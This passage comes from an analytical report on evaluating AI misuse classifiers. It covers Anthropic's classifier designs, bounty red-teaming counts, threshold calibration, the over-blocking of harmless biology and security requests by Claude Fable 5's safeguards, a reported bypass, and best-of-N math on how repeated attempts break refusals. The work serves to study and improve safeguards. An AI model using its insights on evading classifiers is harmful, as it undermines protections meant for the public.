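For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the screen with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already produces while writing an answer. The probe takes almost no computation and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so average computation fell to about 5.5% of that classifier's, an eighth of the previous figure. Anthropic estimates the extra computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

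The researchers tested the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of conversations, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all conversations for refusal. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have made the refusal rate far too high for a commercial service. The 0.05% figure doesn't apply to later models such as Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers had a much wider safety margin.

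Screening has a price, because the larger classifier can't catch an attack that never reaches it. If the screen misses a share *m*₁ of harmful conversations and the larger classifier clears a share *m*₂ of those it receives, then

miss rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂

If, for example, the screen missed 2% of attacks and the larger classifier missed 5% of those it received, the system would miss 6.9% of attacks. The screen therefore needs a low threshold. In the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the screen flagged the vast majority of attacks recorded in earlier tests.

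Google DeepMind developed a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the rest to a larger model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the larger model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the model alone. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the evidence is much stronger for the saving in computation than for the gain in accuracy.

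### Fixing one rate to compare the other

Suppose classifier A misses 10% of attacks and refuses 0.5% of ordinary conversations, while classifier B misses 20% and refuses 0.1%. A may be better at recognizing attacks, or its developer may have chosen a lower threshold. To find out, a tester can lower B's threshold until it also refuses 0.5%. If B then misses 5% of attacks, it is the better classifier at that refusal rate. The result may differ at another rate, so the tester should choose one that the developer could accept in practice.

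For Cunningham and colleagues, that rate was the 0.1% mentioned earlier, measured on chatbot conversations from WildChat. They set three classifiers to that rate: the older design, the exchange classifier, and the larger classifier from the two-stage system, running on its own. Sharma and colleagues had also fixed limits on false positives before maximizing the share of attacks caught. They allowed an increase of up to five percentage points on OR-Bench and set stricter limits for longer WildChat conversations.

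As in the earlier malware example, an overall rate can hide problems for a small group. In one comparison at an overall flag rate of 0.1%, a probe resisted recorded attacks almost as well as a classifier that uses much more compute, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A fairer comparison would also cap the flag rate for scientists.

Kramár and colleagues instead chose thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of the two rates, in which a one-point rise in false positives on ordinary traffic counted as much as a ten-point rise in misses. Because misuse is rare, a single miss still counted far more than a single wrong block. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a one-point rise in false positives means about 10,000 more wrong blocks and a ten-point rise in misses means ten more successful attacks, so one miss counts as much as about 1,000 wrong blocks.

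The weighted sum makes the tradeoff explicit, but both rates can still vary between systems. The data for choosing thresholds also included no harmless questions about cybersecurity. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts in the final test and 6.7% of harmless security questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier, the rates were 0.3% and 14.1%.

Anthropic's own comparison over time has a similar weakness. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 version's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was a statistically uncertain increase in refusals for a version with different rules, while the 0.05% is the share of all requests flagged in a month of traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and ran it on live traffic, it refused 0.073% of requests. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third,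 much smaller than the improvement in cost.

### Counting rare vulnerabilities

With refusal rates low, the main question was whether the newer designs resisted attack better. Cunningham and colleagues counted serious vulnerabilities and divided the total by the number of queries attackers had sent. They defined a serious vulnerability as a method that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This definition partly addresses Willison's objection because a method no longer has to work on every question to count.

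The table adds 95% intervals calculated from the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count of rare, independent events. For the exchange classifier, testers found two vulnerabilities, which is consistent with an expected count between 0.24 and 7.22. Dividing those limits by 226, the number of queries in thousands, gives the interval for the rate per thousand queries.

| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval | Refusals on live traffic |
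|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older design's, and Anthropic says the new classifier cut successful attacks by more than half. But the intervals overlap almost completely. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so a direct comparison of the counts is useful. If the two designs were equally resistant, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The same calculation for the final system and the older design gives about 15%, so neither result is strong evidence of an improvement.

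The evidence of improvement is stronger when the three newer designs are combined, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more resistant than the older design, a result this good would happen about 4.5% of the time. The new approach therefore probably helped, but the data can't show which of the newer designs is best. Testers would need roughly two million queries on each system to reliably detect a difference as large as the one between 0.019 and 0.009.

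The true uncertainty is larger because the Poisson calculation treats every query as an independent try with the same chance of success. A skilled attacker may send hundreds of related queries while developing a single method, so a few skilled people can determine the result. The number of queries also depends partly on the safeguard, because the researchers counted only people who had more than 5% of their queries blocked.

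The test conditions also changed. The systems guarded different Claude models, and for the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave attackers sample questions with grading guides. It raised the top reward to $35,000 but paid less for methods that worked on fewer questions. The sample questions should have made attackers more effective, which would make the newer systems' results more impressive. However, the lower payments for partial success may have discouraged some reports, making those systems look stronger than they were.

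Cunningham and colleagues also report that testers found no universal bypass of the final system in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries. Testers had found four in 695,000 queries to the older design. At that rate, they would find an average of 1.1 in 198,000 queries, and none about 32% of the time. This result is good news, but there was a fair chance of the same result with the older design.

Paid testing can also miss bypasses that other experts find. Nobody in the reward programme got the two-stage system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model, but specialists outside the programme found universal bypasses using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system could also have universal bypasses that paid testing missed.

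Some failures were unrelated to how well the classifiers recognized attacks. In the 2025 test, one apparent universal bypass was actually a software fault that kept sending text for a short time after the classifier had flagged it. Cunningham and colleagues also found faults that were as useful to an attacker as a bypass. Testing a classifier on its own would miss these faults, so it is worth attacking the complete product as well.

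### Thresholds on real traffic

A threshold that gives the intended false positive rate on test prompts may give a very different one on real requests. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this for five detectors of attempted bypasses, run with four small open models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions.

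MTK, the detector studied most closely, compares a model's internal calculations for a new prompt with those for sets of known harmless and harmful prompts. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. The other detectors usually flagged more than 5% too. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded that rate.

Part of this could be chance because each threshold came from only 200 prompts, but chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%. When the researchers set MTK's threshold with equally small samples of real users' prompts, it produced fewer false positives. The main cause was that MTK scored the curated prompts lower than real ones, so a threshold just above most of the curated prompts' scores was too low for real users.

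On Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve types with the curated threshold, but only 57.0% with the corrected threshold, which was based on real prompts. Much of its apparent success came from flagging too many prompts of every kind, so the original catch rate was misleading even as a measure of misuse resistance alone.

Thresholds based on one set of real users' prompts worked better on another set, though not perfectly. This supports Anthropic's choice of WildChat, and Anthropic's own figures fit the same pattern. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Conversations from another company's chatbot are good for choosing a threshold, but a developer still has to check the result on its own traffic.

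Detection rates also depend on the type of attack. Kramár and colleagues tested one probe that missed 10% of attacks similar to its training examples and 88% of a kind left out of its training data. A better probe design mostly closed that gap. Tehabsim and colleagues used only published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so their catch rates are probably higher than they would be against a determined attacker. Their models are also small and several years old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about Claude or Gemini.

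### What a ranking score can hide

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is convenient because it can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but a detector in use needs a threshold to decide which prompts to flag.

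For one type of attack on Llama 3, MTK had a high AUROC (0.918) but caught only 0.2% of the attacks when its threshold allowed about 5% false positives. These results are compatible. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of harmless prompts is higher than every attack's score, so the detector catches none of them.

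A small change in the threshold can take such a detector from missing most attacks to catching all of them. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the same type of attack at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Whether the extra 2.2 percentage points are acceptable depends on the service. Adding them to the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system would result in 45 times as many refusals.

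At a stricter limit of 1% false positives, none of the detectors that use a model's internal calculations caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although their average AUROC was as high as 0.962. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting, for each type of attack, the share caught at a stated false positive rate. The false positive rate should be measured on realistic traffic.

Separate results for each type of attack matter because a safeguard can stop almost all of one type while letting another through. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a filter that, at the same threshold, blocked all 100 prompts of one type and none of the 100 prompts of another. Its average block rate would be 50% if testers used equal numbers of each type, or 90% if nine in ten prompts were of the type it could detect, but in either case an attacker would use the type it misses.

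Changing a safeguard to catch one type of attack can also make it worse at catching others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of the missed attack type to MTK's reference prompts for Llama 3, MTK went from catching 0.2% of those attacks to catching all of them, but its average for the other eleven types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change made MTK worse at catching both the added type and the others. After such a change, a developer therefore needs to retest the safeguard on attacks it used to catch and on harmless requests.

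## Claude Fable 5 and its wide safety margin

In December 2025, Anthropic's classifiers flagged about one conversation in 2,000 in a trial on live traffic. Six months later, Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers deliberately set to block many harmless requests. Anthropic has since adjusted them several times, usually publishing the change in only one of the two kinds of error.

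### The launch

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that defend important software. On June 9, it released the successor as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model with different safeguards. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5, which has new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one.

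In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had set the classifiers cautiously so it could release the model safely and quickly. Early evidence of misuse resistance was good. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful cybersecurity requests, with or without 30 published bypass techniques.

Biologists lost the most access to the model because the new classifiers caught most questions about biology and chemistry, while earlier ones had covered only a narrow set about biological weapons. Anthropic believed the model could speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons. In one exercise, the company paired six biologists with AI specialists and asked them to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams with one. Six teams are too few to show that the model made up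 for missing expertise, but Anthropic chose not to wait for stronger evidence.

Anthropic calls the extra blocking a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, a typical harmful request scores 0.8, and the threshold is 0.7. An attacker who disguises the request well enough to lower its score to 0.6 gets through. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier blocks the disguised request, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. A weak bypass may then unlock only requests in the margin, most of which are harmless.

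### Fallback

When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. Fallback is a third outcome, between an answer from Claude Fable 5 and a refusal.

| | Fable 5 answers | Weaker model answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Miss | Less serious miss | Correct block |
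| **Harmless request** | Full help | Possibly worse help | False positive |

For harmless requests, the cost depends on how much worse the weaker model is. If the classifiers send a share *f* of harmless requests to fallback, and a fallback answer is worth a share *w* of a Fable 5 answer, then

average value of an answer = 1 − *f*(1 − *w*)

If *f* is 5% and *w* is 90%, users lose only 0.5% of the value on average. But *w* varies with the task. Opus 4.8 can define a protein, but it may fail on a long technical project that the better model could complete.

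Fallback also changes what counts as a successful attack, because a blocked attacker can still try the weaker model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's safeguard tests of a later version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. This is a good result for the classifiers, since none of those attackers got the stronger model's help. But a test that counted every fallback as a correct block would have recorded no successful attacks.

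When a classifier flags a request, developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get a refusal unless they have set up fallback themselves. The same classifier can therefore leave one customer with a worse answer and another with no answer.

### Which rate applied at launch

Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. Press reports have also given the launch rate as 0.05%, which is the figure for an older system. A third figure, 0.03%, refers to only one of the new safeguards.

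| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | Conversations flagged in the trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that began in December 2025 |
| Under 5% | Fable 5 sessions with at least one fallback, from any of the classifiers that used it |
| About 0.03% | Anthropic's estimate of the traffic affected by the original safeguard against AI development |

The rates for Fable 5 also count different things. A session can include many requests, and a single block is enough to put it in the 5%. If each request has the same independent chance *p* of triggering a fallback, then in sessions of *n* requests

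share of sessions with a fallback = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each session had 20 requests, a 5% session rate would mean that only about 0.26% of requests triggered a fallback. This conversion is rough because real blocks cluster in sessions about biology or security. Still, it shows that Fable 5's safeguards were probably not 100 times stricter than the older system's, even though 5% is 100 times 0.05%.

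For users, the share of sessions is arguably the better measure. After a fallback, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so one wrong block early in a long session can affect everything after it.

### Complaints and a hidden safeguard

Users began complaining within a day. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how a journalist triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?", although Fable 5 answered the same question normally soon afterwards. These anecdotes can't establish a rate, but they don't contradict Anthropic's figure, since a 5% rate would mean 50,000 interrupted sessions in every million.

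Most of the early anger was about the safeguard against AI development, which Anthropic had designed to make Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user. In the original system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Critics pointed out that academics could no longer trust their own tests of the model. A tester who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model was weak or a safeguard had made the answer worse, so nobody outside the company could have measured the false positive rate.

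Anthropic backed down within 48 hours and switched to visible fallback. In a statement from its ClaudeDevs developer account, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It warned that the change would cause more false positives until the classifiers improved. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic published no figures for the increase. The visible fallback was still worth some extra blocks, because users can report a wrong block or use another model only if they know about it.

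### Scores with refusals counted as failures

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares how independent testers handled Fable 5's refusals. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. One used Opus 4.8's answers to the questions that Fable 5 refused, and the other counted those refusals as failures.

| Test | With fallback answers | Refusals counted as failures |
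|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On the science test, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The difference between the two scores, 37.6 percentage points, is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Fable 5 must have refused at least that share, and probably about 40%, since Opus 4.8 would have got some of the refused questions wrong. These are exam questions with known answers, so nearly all of the refusals were presumably false positives.

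The overall index fell by only 0.22 points because it contains few tasks of the kind that the classifiers block. Each group of tasks affects the index in proportion to its share, so a fall of 37.6 points in a group that made up 0.6% of the index would explain the whole change. Someone choosing a model for office work could reasonably rely on the index, but it would badly mislead a scientist.

As in the earlier malware example, Anthropic's 5% figure can hide a blocked group. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. If few sessions were about those subjects, the refusals would barely affect an average over all sessions.

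The right score depends on how someone uses the model. The higher score describes what app users experience, since they get the fallback answer, while the lower one applies to developers who haven't set up fallback. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published only blended scores. Its index put Fable 5 first, 3.5% above Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of Fable 5's tasks, so the index probably understates the gap between the models.

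Agents' Last Exam, a set of long technical tasks, reports results with and without fallback separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself. When the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8, often partway through a task, the pass rate was 17.6%. The interrupted tasks may have been harder, so fallback may not explain the whole difference. But Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% when it worked alone, which suggests that fallback lowers performance more on long tasks than on exam questions.

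Counting refusals as failures also makes it harder to tell how dangerous models are becoming. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower than older ones on dangerous biology tasks because their safeguards trigger refusals. In those cases, a low score reflects a strong safeguard and is weak evidence of what the model could do without it.

As a safeguard, Anthropic stores everything sent to Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official reasoning tests on the model because Anthropic would have stored the secret test questions.

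### A minor bypass and a total shutdown

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed both models under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

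The Amazon researchers used their method to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same. Several could find the same flaws, and all eight it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution.

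If that is right, the service became completely unavailable for more than two weeks because of a miss that gave attackers almost nothing new. The conclusion comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but other researchers could check it by running the same tests on the other models. The government's decision made some sense, because nobody yet knew whether the method would work on more dangerous requests.

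The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter for the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and that government testers called the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

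The 99% figure applies to one known method, so it doesn't measure the miss rate for attacks in general. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts or variations it tested. If attempts are independent, a tester needs 299 blocked attempts in a row to be 95% confident that a safeguard blocks at least 99% of them.

Anthropic also said that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. BridgeMind, a benchmark project, published a small before-and-after test. According to Rentier Digital, a blog, the classifiers sent nine of BridgeMind's 12 debugging tasks to Opus 4.8, and BridgeMind scored those nine as zero. Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. If it had matched its old average on the other three tasks, its score would have been 21.6 with the nine zeros included, so there is no sign that the model itself got worse.

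Nine out of 12 is 75%, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 95%, and the tasks may not resemble ordinary programming. Even a rate of 43% would be a serious problem for programmers, and the problem came from a change meant to stop a bypass that Anthropic considered minor.

### Four kinds of security request

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block. It sorted requests into four categories.

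| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotaging a power grid, writing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
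| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The middle two categories make the false positive rate hard to define. Suppose the classifier receives 1,000 legitimate security requests and blocks 10% of the 700 benign ones, 50% of the 200 low-risk ones and all 100 high-risk ones. The false positive rate is 10% if only benign requests count as harmless, 19% if low-risk requests also count, and 27% if high-risk requests count too.

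Both rates are reasonable measures. The 10% is how often the classifier blocks something Anthropic clearly wants to allow, and the 27% is how often legitimate users fail to get the help they ask for. The second rate is what matters to a penetration tester with a signed contract. Blocking that tester may follow Anthropic's policy exactly and still be a failure of legitimate usability. Publishing the rate for each category would remove the need to choose one definition.

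### Grading a bypass by the harm it allows

The dispute over Amazon's method showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was. Anthropic proposed a draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It wants each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

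- capability gain, or how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many kinds of target or attack it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the method

The grader adds the scores, unless the capability gain is zero, in which case the bypass is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would probably be rated CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything it unlocked. The grader may raise the final level, but not lower it, to account for bypasses that addition would underrate, such as a narrow and unreliable one that reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

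Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious. The same bypass today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Rating bypasses this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but severity can then fall over time without any improvement in the safeguard. A developer might report fewer serious bypasses each year only because its competitors' models had caught up.

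The scale improves on counting all misses equally because it accounts for their seriousness, much as the packaging rules consider how many doses of a medicine would harm a child. But it doesn't grade wrong blocks, which also vary in seriousness, from a blocked greeting that the user can retype to a hospital's security team losing help during an attack. Without a similar scale for wrong blocks, a company can explain that a bypass did little harm more easily than a customer can show that a block did a lot.

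### The biology update

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the original had blocked almost all biology questions. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and trained a new version. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could ask about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

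This was clearly a large gain for ordinary users. How much it reduced misuse resistance is unknown, because Anthropic didn't publish the miss rate before or after the change. It said only that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research questions.

The miss rate matters particularly here because the old classifier blocked almost everything, so its miss rate could rise much more than it could fall. The new classifier allows far more questions, so it probably lets through at least a few more harmful ones, unless it separates harmful questions from harmless ones almost perfectly.

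Suppose a million biology requests include 100 harmful ones, the old classifier blocked everything, and the new one blocks 15% of the harmless requests. The update then frees about 850,000 harmless requests. The 85% figure is the same whether the update also lets through one more harmful request or 20 more. Few people would object to one. With 20, there is one extra miss for about every 42,500 harmless requests freed, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the 20 people could do with the help.

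Anthropic also left out the fallback rates themselves. An 85% reduction could take the share of harmless biology questions blocked from 100% to 15% or from 20% to 3%. In August, the company described the figure as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would match only if nearly all of the original fallbacks had been for elementary questions. Professional researchers probably saw much less improvement than 85%, since most of their questions still fall back.

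### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with looser cybersecurity safeguards. It reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software flaws. Anthropic's summary describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure.

Permitting a task removes blocks without making the classifier more accurate. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 30 times to stop people looking for flaws, as the old policy required, and 70 times by mistake. If the new ones intervene 40 times, all by mistake, interventions have fallen by 60% but mistakes by only 43%. Users benefit from fewer blocks whether the policy or the classifier changed, but a tester who wants to know whether the classifier has improved has to run the old and new versions on the same requests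 with the same labels.

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so comparing their scores shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 60.9%, even though Opus 4.8 completed the tasks that the cybersecurity safeguards blocked. As paddo points out, the safeguards lowered the score by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is a better test of usability than a comparison of two different models, although chance may account for part of the gap.

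The gap may be smaller in Fable 5.2, released in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific computing. The earlier gap of 5.1 points came from a different test, so the fall to 0.7 points doesn't prove that the safeguards improved. The 0.7-point difference could also be chance, because the standard error on the scientific computing test was at least 3.5 points for earlier models.

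Fable 5.2 still has a wide safety margin. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security work and advises against using Fable for professional biology research. Offensive security requests fall back to Opus 4.8, while requests about dual-use biology or advanced AI development fall back to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer.

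The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block when the user's own question is harmless. A benchmark of short typed questions would miss these false positives. Some wrong blocks also cost customers money, because Anthropic charges for API requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers stop before an answer begins. Anthropic's reason is that false positives are rarest with these three classifiers, but it doesn't say how rare they are.

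### Verified access

Anthropic's long-term solution is to give professionals different safeguards. Project Glasswing was the first program to do this, and Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to it. The Cyber Verification Program now covers Mythos 5.2 and several less capable models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, the equivalent for biologists, relaxes only the biology safeguards, so a verified biologist still can't use the model to write an exploit.

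OpenAI has similar arrangements. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, people who verify their identity face fewer blocks on security work. A separate programme offers vetted life-science institutions a less restricted model for biology.

Confirming someone's identity makes it easier to hold that person responsible for misuse but doesn't establish that their work is legitimate. Reviewing their employer or research project gives better evidence of legitimacy, but takes longer and favours people at established institutions. Less formal checks also affect people who never apply. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is taking account of "trust signals" from users' accounts as it refines its safeguards. Two people may therefore get different answers to the same question without knowing why.

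Once safeguards vary between users, a single false positive rate and miss rate no longer describe the system. A tester also needs to know how many legitimate applicants the company rejects and how many malicious ones it admits. Suppose that the ordinary safeguards block a share *f*₁ of professionals' legitimate requests, the relaxed ones block a share *f*₂, and a share *v* of professionals have verified access. If all professionals send about the same number of requests, then

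false positive rate for professionals = *vf*₂ + (1 − *v*)*f*₁

If *f*₁ is 60%, *f*₂ is 5%, half of all professionals apply and the company wrongly rejects 10% of them, then *v* is 45% and the rate is about 35%. Ending the wrongful rejections would lower the rate only to 32.5%. If everyone applied and the company still wrongly rejected 10%, the rate would be 10.5%. A programme that few people know about can leave most of the problem in place even if it wrongly rejects no one, as with the patients who didn't know they could ask for an ordinary cap.

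Some professionals can't get access at all. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of American organizations could use it. A hospital security team in Kenya would not have appeared among the rejected applicants, so a fair test has to count everyone with a legitimate need.

Wrongful admissions can do more damage than their number suggests. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the miss rates of the ordinary and relaxed safeguards, and people with verified access send a share *q* of harmful requests, then

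miss rate = *qm*₂ + (1 − *q*)*m*₁

With *m*₁ at 5%, *m*₂ at 80% and *q* at 2%, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to 6.5%. The extra misses are also likely to be the worst, because they come from a model with its most dangerous abilities available. *q* has to include both attackers the company admits by mistake and attackers who steal a verified account, because the effect is the same.

Wrongful rejections are easier to find than wrongful approvals, because people who are denied access have a reason to complain and a second reviewer can check a sample of decisions. A malicious user with verified access will try to look like an ordinary professional. Anthropic could estimate how often it admits such people by having testers apply with false credentials. Its descriptions of its programmes don't give a rate for either error.

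Verification can also distort the fallback rate for everyone else. Suppose that security professionals account for 2% of Fable sessions and trigger a fallback in 90% of them, while other users trigger one in 3% of theirs. The overall rate is 4.7%. If half of the professionals move to Mythos, Fable's rate falls to 3.9%, although its classifiers haven't changed and the remaining professionals still trigger a fallback in 90% of their sessions.

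## What many attempts do to a success rate

The benchmarks described so far mostly send each harmful request once, but an attacker can send it again. Language models choose each word partly at random, so a model may refuse a request and then answer it on the next try. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, and repeating a request gives nearly the same answer. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, sets the temperature to 0.8 by default.

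Repetition probably weakens some safeguards more than others. A classifier that scores only the user's message should give identical messages the same score. The results of a model's refusal training, or of a classifier that scores its answers, can vary between attempts because the model samples a new answer each time.

### The same chance every time

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same chance *p*, and no attempt affects another. An attempt fails with chance 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*k*, and

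chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. A tester could easily miss this weakness in a small test. Sending 50 requests once each would produce no successes about 61% of the time.

### When some requests are weaker than others

A model may refuse one harmful request every time and often answer another. The formula still works for each request, but using the average *p* gives the wrong overall result. If one of 100 requests always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1% after one attempt at each request and still 1% after 100.

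Most real cases fall between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe them with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). If each request's *p* comes from this distribution, then

share of requests broken within *k* attempts = 1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *k*)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *k*)]

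where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The table compares two sets of requests that both have an average success rate of 1%.

| Attempts per request | Broken if every request has *p* = 1% | Broken if *p* follows Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 50% |

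The gap arises because, under Beta(0.1, 9.9), a few requests account for most of the vulnerability. About 6% of requests have a success chance above 5%, and they produce nearly two-thirds of all first-attempt successes. They break early, and breaking them again adds nothing to the total. About half of the requests have a chance below one in 10,000, so 100 attempts hardly ever break them.

More attempts can push the success rate above 22%. When the number of attempts *k* is large, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*^−α. If α is 0.1, each tenfold increase in attempts breaks about a fifth of the remaining requests.

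### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

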